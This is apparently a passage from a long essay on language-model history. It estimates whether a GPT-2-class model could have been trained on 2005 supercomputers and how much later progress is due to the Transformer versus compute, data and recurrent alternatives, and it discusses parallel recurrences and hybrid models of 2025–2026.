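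| nanochat without the better text | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 14 days | 20 days | 40 days |

The last row is the most relevant to a team that knew everything about methods but had only the text of its time. It is also the least certain, because it depends on Byrnes' guess about the text. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and did not check the breakdown in detail.

With those methods, the team would not have needed BlueGene/L. Thunderbird, a cluster of Dell servers at Sandia National Laboratories, had a peak speed of 57.6 TFLOP/s. If a training program had reached the same share of peak speed as the two simulations did on BlueGene/L, Thunderbird would have finished the training in four to eight months.

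### Was there enough text?

GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text, taken from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. At about four characters per token, that is ten billion tokens. By 2007, Google was training n-gram models on two trillion tokens, about 200 times as many. This is evidence against the doubt, raised by a reader of Dynomight's essay, that anyone could have collected as much text as GPT-2 used in 2005.

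Other teams would have had to gather the pages themselves, which was feasible. A program that downloads ten pages a second could collect eight million in about nine days, and the result would have fitted on one hard disk. Choosing good pages was harder. Reddit opened only in June 2005, so a team would have had to use something other than its votes, such as the number of links to a page. This might have made the model somewhat worse. A lack of text would not have prevented the project, at least at a search company.

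### Why nobody tried

Two easy explanations for why BlueGene/L never trained a language model are that nobody had invented the Transformer and that the laboratory was interested in nuclear weapons. Dynomight accepts both but thinks they leave open why people didn't work on the invention sooner or build a supercomputer for it, when they could have done either.

Dynomight imagines that civilisation collapses and that after a thousand years people get back to the technology of 2005. They have forgotten everything about language models except that 10²¹ FLOP and a great deal of text are enough to make a useful one. Dynomight suspects that knowing this, even without a design to copy, would lead them to build one sooner than we did, before they had the computers of the late 2010s.

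Nobody knew either of those things in 2005. Researchers did not know how to make language models much better, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the result would be. By contrast, when the United States decided in 1961 to land on the Moon, its engineers understood the physics and it was clear what success would look like. A laboratory director in 2005 would have had to commit months of time on the world's fastest computer to a method whose best published result on news text was an 8% improvement over counting words.

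According to Dynomight, AI instead advanced through a feedback loop. Cheaper computing let people try bigger models, and some promising results attracted more people and money, which led to better ideas and still bigger models. Once researchers could predict the benefit of a larger model, from about 2018 on, spending on AI became more like spending on the Moon programme. A demonstration can therefore matter more than the technical details behind it, because it shows others that the effort is worth making.

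The costs support this account. By 2019 a team could find out what GPT-2 could do for about $43,000, which a company can spend on an idea that might not work. In 2005 the same experiment would have required millions of dollars' worth of time on someone else's machine. Cheap computing made the training possible, and it also made enough people curious about it that someone would try.

It is harder to say whether the ideas depended more on better computers or on more people. Byrnes quotes a 2018 claim by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could plausibly have come close to the best AI results of 2017 within three years. If he is right, researchers develop the methods quickly once they have the machines. Most of the Transformer's parts appeared within five years of AlexNet, which fits the claim but would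 fit equally well if the rush of people and money into the field after 2012 had mattered more than the chips. Byrnes leans towards Christiano's view but makes an exception for rare changes of approach, and the move from LSTM to the Transformer may have been one.

### What hindsight could have achieved

Someone who arrived in 2005 with the Transformer paper, a good knowledge of how to train such models and permission to use BlueGene/L could probably have built a model like GPT-2 within a year or two, most of it spent writing software. Someone with the methods of 2026 could have done it on a less powerful machine. Neither could have built GPT-3, because training it on BlueGene/L would have taken more than nine years even if better learning methods had cut the computation to a fifth.

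The model would have been a curiosity at first, with little chance as a product against the search engines of 2005. GPT-2 could write a few plausible paragraphs but then tended to become incoherent. Its six gigabytes of weights would not have fit in an ordinary PC's memory, and a server that could read five gigabytes a second from memory would have produced less than one token per second.

A GPT-2 built in the 2000s would have been valuable as a demonstration. If Dynomight is right about the loop, money might have flowed into neural networks and suitable chips several years earlier. The gain would have been limited, because GPT-3 needed about 300 times as much computing as GPT-2. China's Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer of 2013, ran Linpack at about 34,000 TFLOP/s. At that speed, it would have needed three and a half months to train GPT-3. Researchers who knew what we know now could therefore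 have used the government supercomputers of the time to build GPT-2 more than a decade earlier and GPT-3 about seven years earlier.

Without hindsight, 2005 was too early to build a Transformer language model. Nobody had the design. The groups most interested in neural language models had too little computing power to find it by trial and error, or to see its advantage if they had stumbled on it, and the groups with enough computing power had no reason to look for it.

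## How much of the progress since 2017 is due to the Transformer?

Language models have improved greatly since 2017, but their builders changed many things at once. They replaced LSTMs with Transformers, used thousands of times as much compute, trained on better text and kept adjusting their methods. Several groups have tried to separate the effects of these changes. Their figures mostly cover pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The two largest studies stop in 2023, before companies began to train models to reason at length.

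### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure the value of a new design by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the old design's performance. This lets them compare the benefit of a better design with the benefit of more compute.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, worked out two gains from the translation results of 2017. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, and the best older system that it beat took 7.7 × 10¹⁹:

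7.7 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 23

The larger Transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, against 1.2 × 10²¹ for an older system with a similar score, which gives a gain of 52. Sanderson and colleagues therefore put the Transformer's gain at 20 to 50. (They describe the first comparison as English–French, but its figures belong to English–German.)

That range is probably too high because both older systems were ensembles, whose compute includes the training of several models. Gehring's single English–French model used an eighth of the ensemble's compute and scored less than a point lower. Compared with that model, the larger Transformer's gain is only about 6.5-fold, though this figure is a little too low because the Transformer also translated better.

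### Why the gain can grow with scale

A gain measured on small models need not hold for large ones. Suppose that more compute lowers the loss of both designs along a power law, leaving aside the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The LSTM's loss is A × C⁻ᵃ and the Transformer's is B × C⁻ᵇ. An LSTM trained with compute C then matches a Transformer trained with a smaller amount C′ when

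A × C⁻ᵃ = B × C′⁻ᵇ

Solving for C′ gives (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b), and dividing C by this gives the gain:

C ÷ C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

The exponents a and b measure how steeply each design's loss falls as the budget C grows. If they are equal, the gain is the same at every budget. If b is larger, the gain grows with the budget, and the Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement. For example, if b is twice a, the gain grows with the square root of C, so a gain of 5 at 10¹⁶ FLOP becomes 50 at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

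Early evidence suggested that the scaling exponents of different architectures were equal. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained six kinds of network for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Error fell along a power law in all four areas as they added data. The language models included LSTMs, so steady improvement with scale is not peculiar to Transformers. Better designs lowered the error curve but did not make it steeper. However, they measured error against the amount of data instead of compute, and their language models were all recurrent, so they did not test the switch to the Transformer.

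In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared LSTMs and Transformers using the same text and context length (the number of tokens a model can use at once). The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the Transformers did, but were worse at later ones. This fits the earlier finding by Khandelwal and colleagues that LSTMs made little use of anything more than about 200 tokens back. The Transformer's gain therefore depends on text length as well as compute, and a test on short passages will make it look smaller.

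### An estimate from published results

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, looked for the gain in results that already existed. They collected test scores for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, most of them from about 200 papers, and fitted a formula to them:

L = A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

Here N and D are the "effective" numbers of weights and training tokens. Ho and colleagues multiplied each actual number by a factor that grows at a steady annual rate, so a model from 2020 counts as larger, and as trained on more text, than an identical model from 2015. That growth is their measure of algorithmic progress, and it implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

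Over nine years, this compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold. That is 10.3 powers of ten, of which compute accounts for 6. Ho and colleagues also used their formula to estimate how much of the improvement in scores came from larger models and more text, and got 60% to 95%. For the improvement from an early Transformer language model of 2018 to GPT-3, the figure was 93%.

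"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" isolates the Transformer's effect by adding a constant to its formula that lowers the loss of every Transformer by the same percentage. The best fit was only 4.6%, but loss falls so slowly with compute in the formula that an older network would need an estimated 7.2 times as much compute for the same reduction, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. In powers of ten, that gain is about a fifth of all the algorithmic progress measured in the study, or nearly two years' worth.

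A constant percentage lets the gain grow only slightly with scale. In Ho and colleagues' model, it rises from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. They also tried formulas in which the exponents could change over time, and these fitted the data about as well, so the published results don't establish whether the gain grows. The main difficulty is that newer models were usually also bigger, so the effects of date and size are hard to separate. Nobody observed a gain of 22,000 directly, because no model trained in 2014 was large enough for the comparison.

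Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since become more doubtful about the rate of progress it estimated. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he describes a criticism by Parker Whitfill as potentially devastating. The study's formula wrongly assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. If Whitfill is right, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

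### Training the old design against the new

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text, a direct comparison that published results could not provide. The figures here come from the revised version of the study, which reports a total gain of 3,360-fold, down from 6,930-fold in the first version. Much of the commentary still quotes the older numbers.

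They began with the small improvements that people have made to the Transformer since 2017. Taking a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, they undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss:

| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each part of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a version of Adam, instead of a simpler training rule | 1.67 |
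| A newer signal for word positions | 1.44 |
| Newer units in the feed-forward layer | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the gains measured in separate tests exaggerates the value of small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer without four of the newer features. The separate estimates, multiplied together, predicted that it would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare testing one older component in a modern model to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the original because the other parts no longer suit it.

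Sanderson and colleagues tested three such changes together on small copies of GPT-2, expecting them to help equally at every size. The combined gain was 3.5 in a model with 50 million weights but only 1.8 in one with 110 million, so some small improvements may help less as models grow.

For the main experiment, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the size of the training steps separately for each design, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute:

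| Design | Loss after C FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |
| Retro Transformer | 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089) |
| Modern Transformer | 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that training cannot remove. The LSTM's exponent is clearly the smallest, and the two Transformers' exponents are nearly equal. This evidence suggests that the benefit of switching from LSTMs depended on scale, while the benefit of later improvements mostly did not. A 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol had also found that Transformers improved more steeply with scale than LSTMs.

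The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. A model at either loss is poor, since it is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens at 5.3, or 80 at 4.4. Even the figure of 29 may involve some extrapolation, because the fitted formula gives about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for an LSTM to reach 4.4, while the largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, estimated by the usual rule of six operations per weight and token.

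With these constants, the earlier formula shows how fast the gap widens. The table compares the LSTM with the retro Transformer, which is closer to the design that people switched to:

| Budget in FLOP | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the Transformer has this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 23 | 63 |
| 10²⁰ | 70 | 280 |
| 10²² | 220 | 1,290 |

The last two columns differ because one fixes the LSTM's training compute at 10²² FLOP and the other fixes the Transformer's. A Transformer needs 1/220 as much compute to match an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP, but an LSTM would need 1,290 times as much to match a Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP. The second figure is larger because it compares better models, and the Transformer's advantage grows as models improve.

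### From 77 to 352

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the budgets of well-known models. They estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 77 at the 2017 scale and by 352 at the 2023 scale, which they put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The constants reproduce these figures only if the budget is the Transformer's, so the figures are comparable to those in the last column of the table.

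The 352 is lower than you would expect from that column because it leaves out the correction of an early mistake. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found, with a model called Chinchilla, that size and text should grow about equally. The mistake wasted little compute on small models but more on large ones, so correcting it is also a scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at a factor of 3.7 for 2023, assuming that developers had followed the earlier advice.

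Everything else they counted, including the small improvements above, is worth a factor of 2.6. The whole calculation is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

or 3,360 without rounding. When gains multiply, researchers usually divide the credit in powers of ten. Since 352 is 10^2.55 and 3,360 is 10^3.53, the switch to the Transformer accounts for 2.55 ÷ 3.53, or 72%, of the progress in methods. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 of Ho and colleagues. Better text could explain some of the difference, as could improvements that Gundlach and colleagues left out.

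The gain from the same change of design grew more than fourfold between 2017 and 2023, from 77 to 352, without any improvement to the design, only because budgets had grown. A study that measures progress over time, like the one by Ho and colleagues, could count this growth as new inventions.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest model in these experiments had one-fiftieth as many weights as GPT-2, and the study extrapolates from its largest LSTM runs to 2023 compute budgets about 100,000 times larger. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic, though he accepts that scale-dependence probably explains much of the progress he had measured. The result is very sensitive to the exponents. If the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still fitting the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain in 2023 could range from 485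 to about 36,000. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain, so the study's ranking of causes is more reliable than its estimate of the total.

The LSTMs may also have performed worse than they could have. Gundlach and colleagues took most of the settings from a 2017 study of small LSTMs. Turning off dropout alone cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They found little research on how to scale up LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning how to scale up Transformers. They used one layer because two did worse at every size they tried, but someone with a 2023 budget would be unlikely to have trained a single-layer LSTM, given that Google's translation system already had eight layers in 2016.

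The short passages in the experiment put both designs at a disadvantage. All models worked on 128 tokens at a time, too few to show the Transformer's advantage on long texts. But the LSTM's error signal went back only 32 tokens during training, so the LSTM had little chance to learn how more distant words are related.

The comparison also applies only to the LSTM as it existed before the Transformer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) tested a modernised LSTM, which reached a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute, and its advantage grew with the length of the text. So the experiment by Gundlach and colleagues doesn't prove that recurrent networks must scale badly.

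### What else improved after 2017?

If most of the gain in methods came from the switch to the Transformer, later changes account for little of it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes guesses that all changes to the core learning method since 2018 have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. He thinks the eight-month halving time mostly reflects the growing gain from the Transformer. A reader objected that Ho and colleagues had models of many sizes from each year after 2018, so their method should in principle separate the effect of date from that of size. Byrnes had first guessed a factor of 3 to 5, but raised it after readers listed dozens of newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Gundlach replied that most of these came after 2023, where the study stops.

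Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods were cutting the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about four every year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips, find that they spend more time waiting for one another, and rewrite its software to keep them as busy as before. Amodei might count the rewrite as progress in methods, but its benefit is already counted in the growth in computing power from the extra chips.

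Gundlach and colleagues may have greatly underestimated the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which replace the feed-forward layer with many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token. They took a fixed gain of 2 from earlier research, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later papers in which the gain grows with compute, one with a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other with 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two estimates clearly conflict, but either would reduce the Transformer's share of the progress. A gain of 7 would lower it from 72% to about 63%, and a gain of 20 would lower it to 56%, though the Transformer would still be the largest item.

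Better training text is a bigger competing explanation for the progress. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call progress in methods is progress in data, and that from 2022 to 2024 developers mostly scaled up models and data. Ho finds this plausible. He now considers a tenfold improvement each year likely. If methods alone explained it, they would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of 2024, and he does not think the two designs differ by nearly that much.

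Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared the gains from newer training text and newer language-model recipes in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using combinations of them, and scored the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text was worth a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipes a factor of 3.7.

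This does not contradict the large share that Gundlach and colleagues give to the Transformer, because every recipe from GPT-2 onwards was a Transformer. The two studies also measured success differently. Well-chosen text helps a model answer exam questions, but it makes less difference to how well the model predicts a fixed sample of ordinary text, which is what loss measures. Patel and Han suspect that choosing text carefully matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from almost anything.

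The estimates for the years after the switch to the Transformer are fairly close if we exclude gains from better training text. Patel and Han's newer recipes gained a factor of 1.24 a year, and Byrnes guesses about 1.3. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds 1.6 a year for models of a fixed size with fixed data. Meanwhile, the compute used for well-known models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year. In these years, developers got much more of their pretraining progress from using more compute than from further changes to the design.

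None of this includes post-training, the stages after pretraining in which a model learns to follow instructions or to reason. Ho and a colleague estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. Patel and Han think that much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Developers applied these methods to Transformers, but a comparison of pretraining losses doesn't show whether the methods would have worked as well on other architectures.

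### The same problem in chess

Chess programs have a longer history, and what gets credit for their progress depends heavily on how the question is posed. In a discussion under Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Paul Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with the much later Stockfish 8. He chose a version of Stockfish without a neural network so that he could ignore the compute used in training.

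Modern software would have let someone win in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than a thousand, so by this measure hardware improved much more. But software matters far more for playing as well as the best programs of 2015, because the old program hardly benefits from extra speed and no realistic computer would bring it up to that level.

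Mark Xu suggested in the same discussion that every method has a range of budgets in which more compute helps, and that new methods succeed largely by extending this range. In the small range where the old methods still work, the new ones may be only a little better. LSTMs and Transformers fit this pattern, except that in the fitted curves the LSTM keeps improving slowly at every budget. If real LSTMs stopped improving at some budget, no amount of compute would let them match Transformers beyond that point, and the gain would be infinite.

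### Why the share has no single answer

Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP to an early Transformer trained with 10²². The curves of Gundlach and colleagues give these losses:

| | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.37 | 3.23 |
| Transformer | 3.77 | 2.73 |

The loss falls by about 1.65 in all. The new design accounts for 0.60 of that, or 36%, if the developer changes the design first, but only 0.51, or 31%, if the larger budget comes first. The developer ends up with the same model either way, so there is no reason to prefer one order. Ho and colleagues averaged over the possible orders when they divided up the scores, which is fair but only a convention.

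Measuring in compute instead of loss gives two more percentages, both different, for the same two models and the same two curves. An LSTM would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the final model, 13 million times the original compute budget. The developer's budget grew only 10,000-fold, so the design accounts for the remaining factor of 1,290, or 44% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The comparison can also start from the original LSTM, which a Transformer would match with a 23rd of the compute. The design then accounts for only a factor of 23, and its share is 25%.

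The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without changing the design. Its methods appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, over which they have a constant twofold gain.

The 72% is a share of the progress in pretraining methods between 2012 and 2023, measured against LSTMs at the largest budgets. If we include the roughly millionfold growth in compute, the same 352-fold gain is about a quarter of the total, counted in powers of ten. With the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, the share is 8%.

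Even these lower figures may understate the Transformer's contribution, because they treat the growth in compute as a separate cause. Developers could spend more partly because they had a design that kept thousands of processors busy and kept improving. Ho and colleagues give this as a reason their estimate may be too low. Patel and Han similarly think that better designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, and less through savings at a fixed budget.

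The Transformer in turn depended on compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods gave a total gain of only about 20 times over those eleven years. Moore's law gives 32 times in a decade, so a group with a small budget gained more from better chips than from better methods, including the Transformer.

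## What would have happened without the Transformer?

If nobody had published the Transformer in 2017, companies might also have spent less on training compute, so its importance depends partly on what researchers would have built instead. Gwern Branwen, the pseudonymous writer who proposed *You Could've Invented Transformers*, argued about this with Paul Christiano in late 2021.

### The argument of 2021

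The wider debate was about whether a single new method could cause a sudden leap in AI. Christiano did not count the switch from LSTMs to Transformers as an example, because he thought its measured effect was too small. Gwern replied that the effect grows with scale. In the comparison by Kaplan and colleagues, LSTMs improved little beyond about 100 million weights, and Gwern said that almost nobody had seen a larger LSTM. He imagined OpenAI spending $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, getting a disappointing result and stopping. In that scenario, the other large language models of 2020 and 2021 would not have followed. Researchers would have decided that recurrent networks worked fairly well, but that further progress would take a new approach or more computing power than they would have for decades.

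Gwern thought history had already confirmed this, since no better recurrent network had appeared. Christiano answered that nobody can observe this "by simply looking", because it depends on what other research people would have done and how well it would have worked. Attention was already popular in LSTM translators by 2017. Christiano asked whether Gwern was imagining that nobody had adopted it after 2014, or that everyone used it for translation but nobody thought of applying it between the words of a single sentence. He found more implausible counterfactuals less interesting.

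Christiano was right about the evidence. By 2018 virtually every system in the main translation contest was a Transformer, so few people were still trying to improve recurrent networks, and Gwern would have seen the same lack of progress by 2021 whether or not a better recurrent network was possible. Gwern's point about investment is harder to dismiss, because companies do not keep paying for larger models that hardly improve.

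### One step or several?

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) predicted that language models would level off before becoming general AI, and that someone would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s. In the discussion that followed on the forum LessWrong, he gave the move from simple, fully connected networks to the Transformer as an example of a jump in technology.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that this had taken several steps, including residual connections and the LSTM, and that at most the last one, from LSTM to Transformer, was a single step. He added that a chart of the best language models' perplexity over time has no jump when the Transformer arrived, only a possible change in slope. In his view, Transformers made better use of budgets that had started to grow shortly before, and this encouraged people to spend more. Another commenter argued that even the last step had several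 parts, since attention was already three years old and the Transformer paper combined several ideas.

Gundlach and colleagues read the history differently, seeing long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. But their measurements fit Kwa's chart quite well, because a design whose advantage starts small and grows with compute changes the slope of the curve gradually instead of causing a sudden jump.

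Ruthenis objected that smooth improvement in performance can hide a switch to a different line of technology. Cars did not come from improving horses; they were poor at first, and people switched when cars became slightly better. However, the Transformer's main idea, attention, grew out of the leading technology of its day. When Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a recurrent translation model, the translations improved at once. Researchers therefore had a reason to keep working on attention without knowing where it would lead, which makes it more likely that somebody else would have taken the last step to the Transformer.

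### How large had LSTMs become?

Gwern's limit of 100 million weights was too low. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google trained an LSTM language model with 1.04 billion weights on about 800 million words of news. It lowered the best perplexity for a single model from 51.3 to 30.0. But about 810 million of the weights were in the output table, which had 1,024 numbers for each of 793,000 words. The recurrent layers had only about 150 million, not far above Gwern's limit.

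Noam Shazeer and colleagues found a way to add weights without enlarging the recurrent part of the network. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, published in January 2017, they put a mixture of experts, made up of thousands of small networks, between two LSTM layers. Their model had about 4.3 billion weights in the experts and used roughly the same arithmetic per word as the 2016 model, but it reached a perplexity of 28.0 after ten passes through the text, down from 34.7. On a collection of 100 billion words, results kept improving up to 68 billion weights and got worse at 137 billion. Shazeer was also one of the inventors of the Transformer, which was published five months later. Without it, he and his colleagues at Google would still have had a method for building very large language models.

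Training a network on raw text and then adapting it to other tasks did not depend on the Transformer. In April 2017 OpenAI described an LSTM that had learned to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, though nobody had trained it to. Two LSTM systems carried the approach further in early 2018. ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, supplied other programs with a vector for each word that depended on the sentence it appeared in, and improved the best results on six language tasks. ULMFiT, by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, classified texts after training on Wikipedia. With 100 labelled examples, it could match a network trained from scratch on up to 100 times as many.

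OpenAI's first GPT, in June 2018, used a Transformer for the same purpose. When the team replaced it with an LSTM, the average score across their tests fell by 5.6 points, which is a clear loss but hardly enough to end a research programme.

Recurrence also didn't stop OpenAI from using large amounts of compute. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, was built around an LSTM and took about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP to train, about 67 times the earlier estimate for GPT-2. But the network had only 159 million weights and learned from games it played against itself, so it doesn't show that a recurrent language model would have made good use of the same compute.

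### How can a recurrent network train in parallel?

An LSTM has to process a text in order because its gates depend on its own previous output. The memory cell itself is much simpler. In the later versions of LSTM, which can also forget, it follows the rule

hₜ = aₜ × hₜ₋₁ + bₜ

Here hₜ is the content of the cell, aₜ is the fraction of the old content that it keeps, and bₜ is the new content. If the network works out aₜ and bₜ from the current token alone, it can do so for every token at the same time. Only the chain of multiplications and additions is left, and a computer can shorten that by combining neighbouring steps. Two steps in a row have the same effect as one step with

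a = a₂ × a₁ and b = a₂ × b₁ + b₂

For example, suppose that the cell starts at zero and always keeps half of its content, and that the new content at four tokens is 4, 2, 6 and 1. Going in order, the cell holds 4, then 4, then 8, then 5. A parallel computer gets to 5 in two rounds:

| Round | Steps combined | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tokens 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 |
| 1 | Tokens 3 and 4, at the same time | 0.25 | 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4 |
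| 2 | Both pairs | 0.0625 | 0.25 × 4 + 4 = 5 |

Each round halves the number of pieces, so 1,024 tokens need ten rounds, plus a few more to recover the values in between, instead of 1,024 steps. Martin and Cundy used this method, called a parallel scan, in their paper on linear recurrence.

The drawback is that a gate can no longer depend on what the cell contains. For example, whether a quotation mark opens or closes a quotation depends on the marks before it, and a single layer of this kind has difficulty tracking them. Stacking layers helps because the second layer's input already contains information about earlier tokens.

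Several designs use recurrences of this sort. Quasi-recurrent networks, which James Bradbury, Stephen Merity and colleagues published in November 2016, compute their gates by convolution over a few neighbouring tokens and ran up to 16 times faster than an LSTM. State-space models, which grew out of control theory, update their hidden state by a linear rule. In Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba (2023), the current token helps determine what such a model keeps. With three billion weights, Mamba matched Transformers twice its size. Hochreiter, one of the inventors of LSTM, led the work on its successor, xLSTM, which comes in two forms. Only one can train in parallel, because it drops the gates' dependence on earlier output. In the scaling results described earlier, xLSTM does better than the Transformer for the same compute.

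*Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024), by Leo Feng, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, simplified an ordinary LSTM by removing the previous output from its gates, along with some other parts. This made a training step on 512 tokens about 235 times faster. On a small collection of Shakespeare's plays, the simplified network predicted text about as well as Mamba and a Transformer. The collection has only about a million characters of text, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

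The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in beefman's online discussion *Were RNNs all we needed?*, concluded that training data matters most and that architecture is not fundamentally important, because designs from many different directions now roughly match the Transformer. The large gap between Transformers and the older LSTMs suggests that he goes too far. A more cautious reading is that several designs are good enough if they can train in parallel and keep improving with scale.

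In 2019, Stephen Merity, one of the inventors of the 2016 design, tested how much of the Transformer was necessary. His network combined an LSTM with a single attention head, and he trained it in under 24 hours on one GPU. On the same 100 million bytes of Wikipedia that Hutter had used for his compression contest, it needed 1.068 bits per character, while a leading Transformer with about twice as many weights needed 0.99. Another Transformer had fewer weights than his network and still did better, so his result made recurrence combined with attention look competitive but not superior.

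### Recurrent layers in the models of 2025 and 2026

By 2026 recurrence was back in some of the largest language models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced an open model from China with 2.8 trillion weights. Of its 93 layers, 69 are recurrent and 24 use full attention, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that the recurrent layers keep a fixed-size memory instead of comparing each new token with all earlier ones.

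This memory descends from the fast weights of 1991 and uses the correction rule of Schlag and colleagues. If the memory returns (0, 3) for a key and the new value is (0, 4), the network adds only the difference, (0, 1). Later researchers added a gate that lets old content fade, and *Kimi Linear* describes Moonshot's version, which controls the fading more finely. The network can train in parallel because it processes text in chunks, with large matrix multiplications that suit a GPU.

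*Kimi Linear* reports that Moonshot's hybrid beat full attention in matched tests on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Moonshot was testing its own design, but it then used that design in its largest model, K3. An upgraded version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra, according to the company's figures in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. So at least one frontier model, K3, is a Transformer only in a loose sense.

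Other developers have made similar choices. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) also used recurrence in three out of every four layers. *HydraHead* (2026) cites two more hybrids from 2026, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Olmo Hybrid. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several earlier and smaller ones, including Griffin, Samba and Zamba.

All of these models keep some attention, mainly because a fixed-size memory is bad at looking things up. Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia tested this in 2024 by giving models a phone book, a list of names and numbers, and asking for one person's number. A Transformer could find the number anywhere in the list. Pure Mamba models of the same size failed once the list got long, though they often got several digits right. A hybrid with attention in about 7% of its layers beat the Transformer on average across twelve standard tests.

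In *Some Attention Is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025), Kurt Felix Michalak and Steven Abreu switched off the attention layers in existing hybrid models, which combine attention and recurrent layers. The models could no longer retrieve anything from the text, and the recurrent layers did not make up for the loss.

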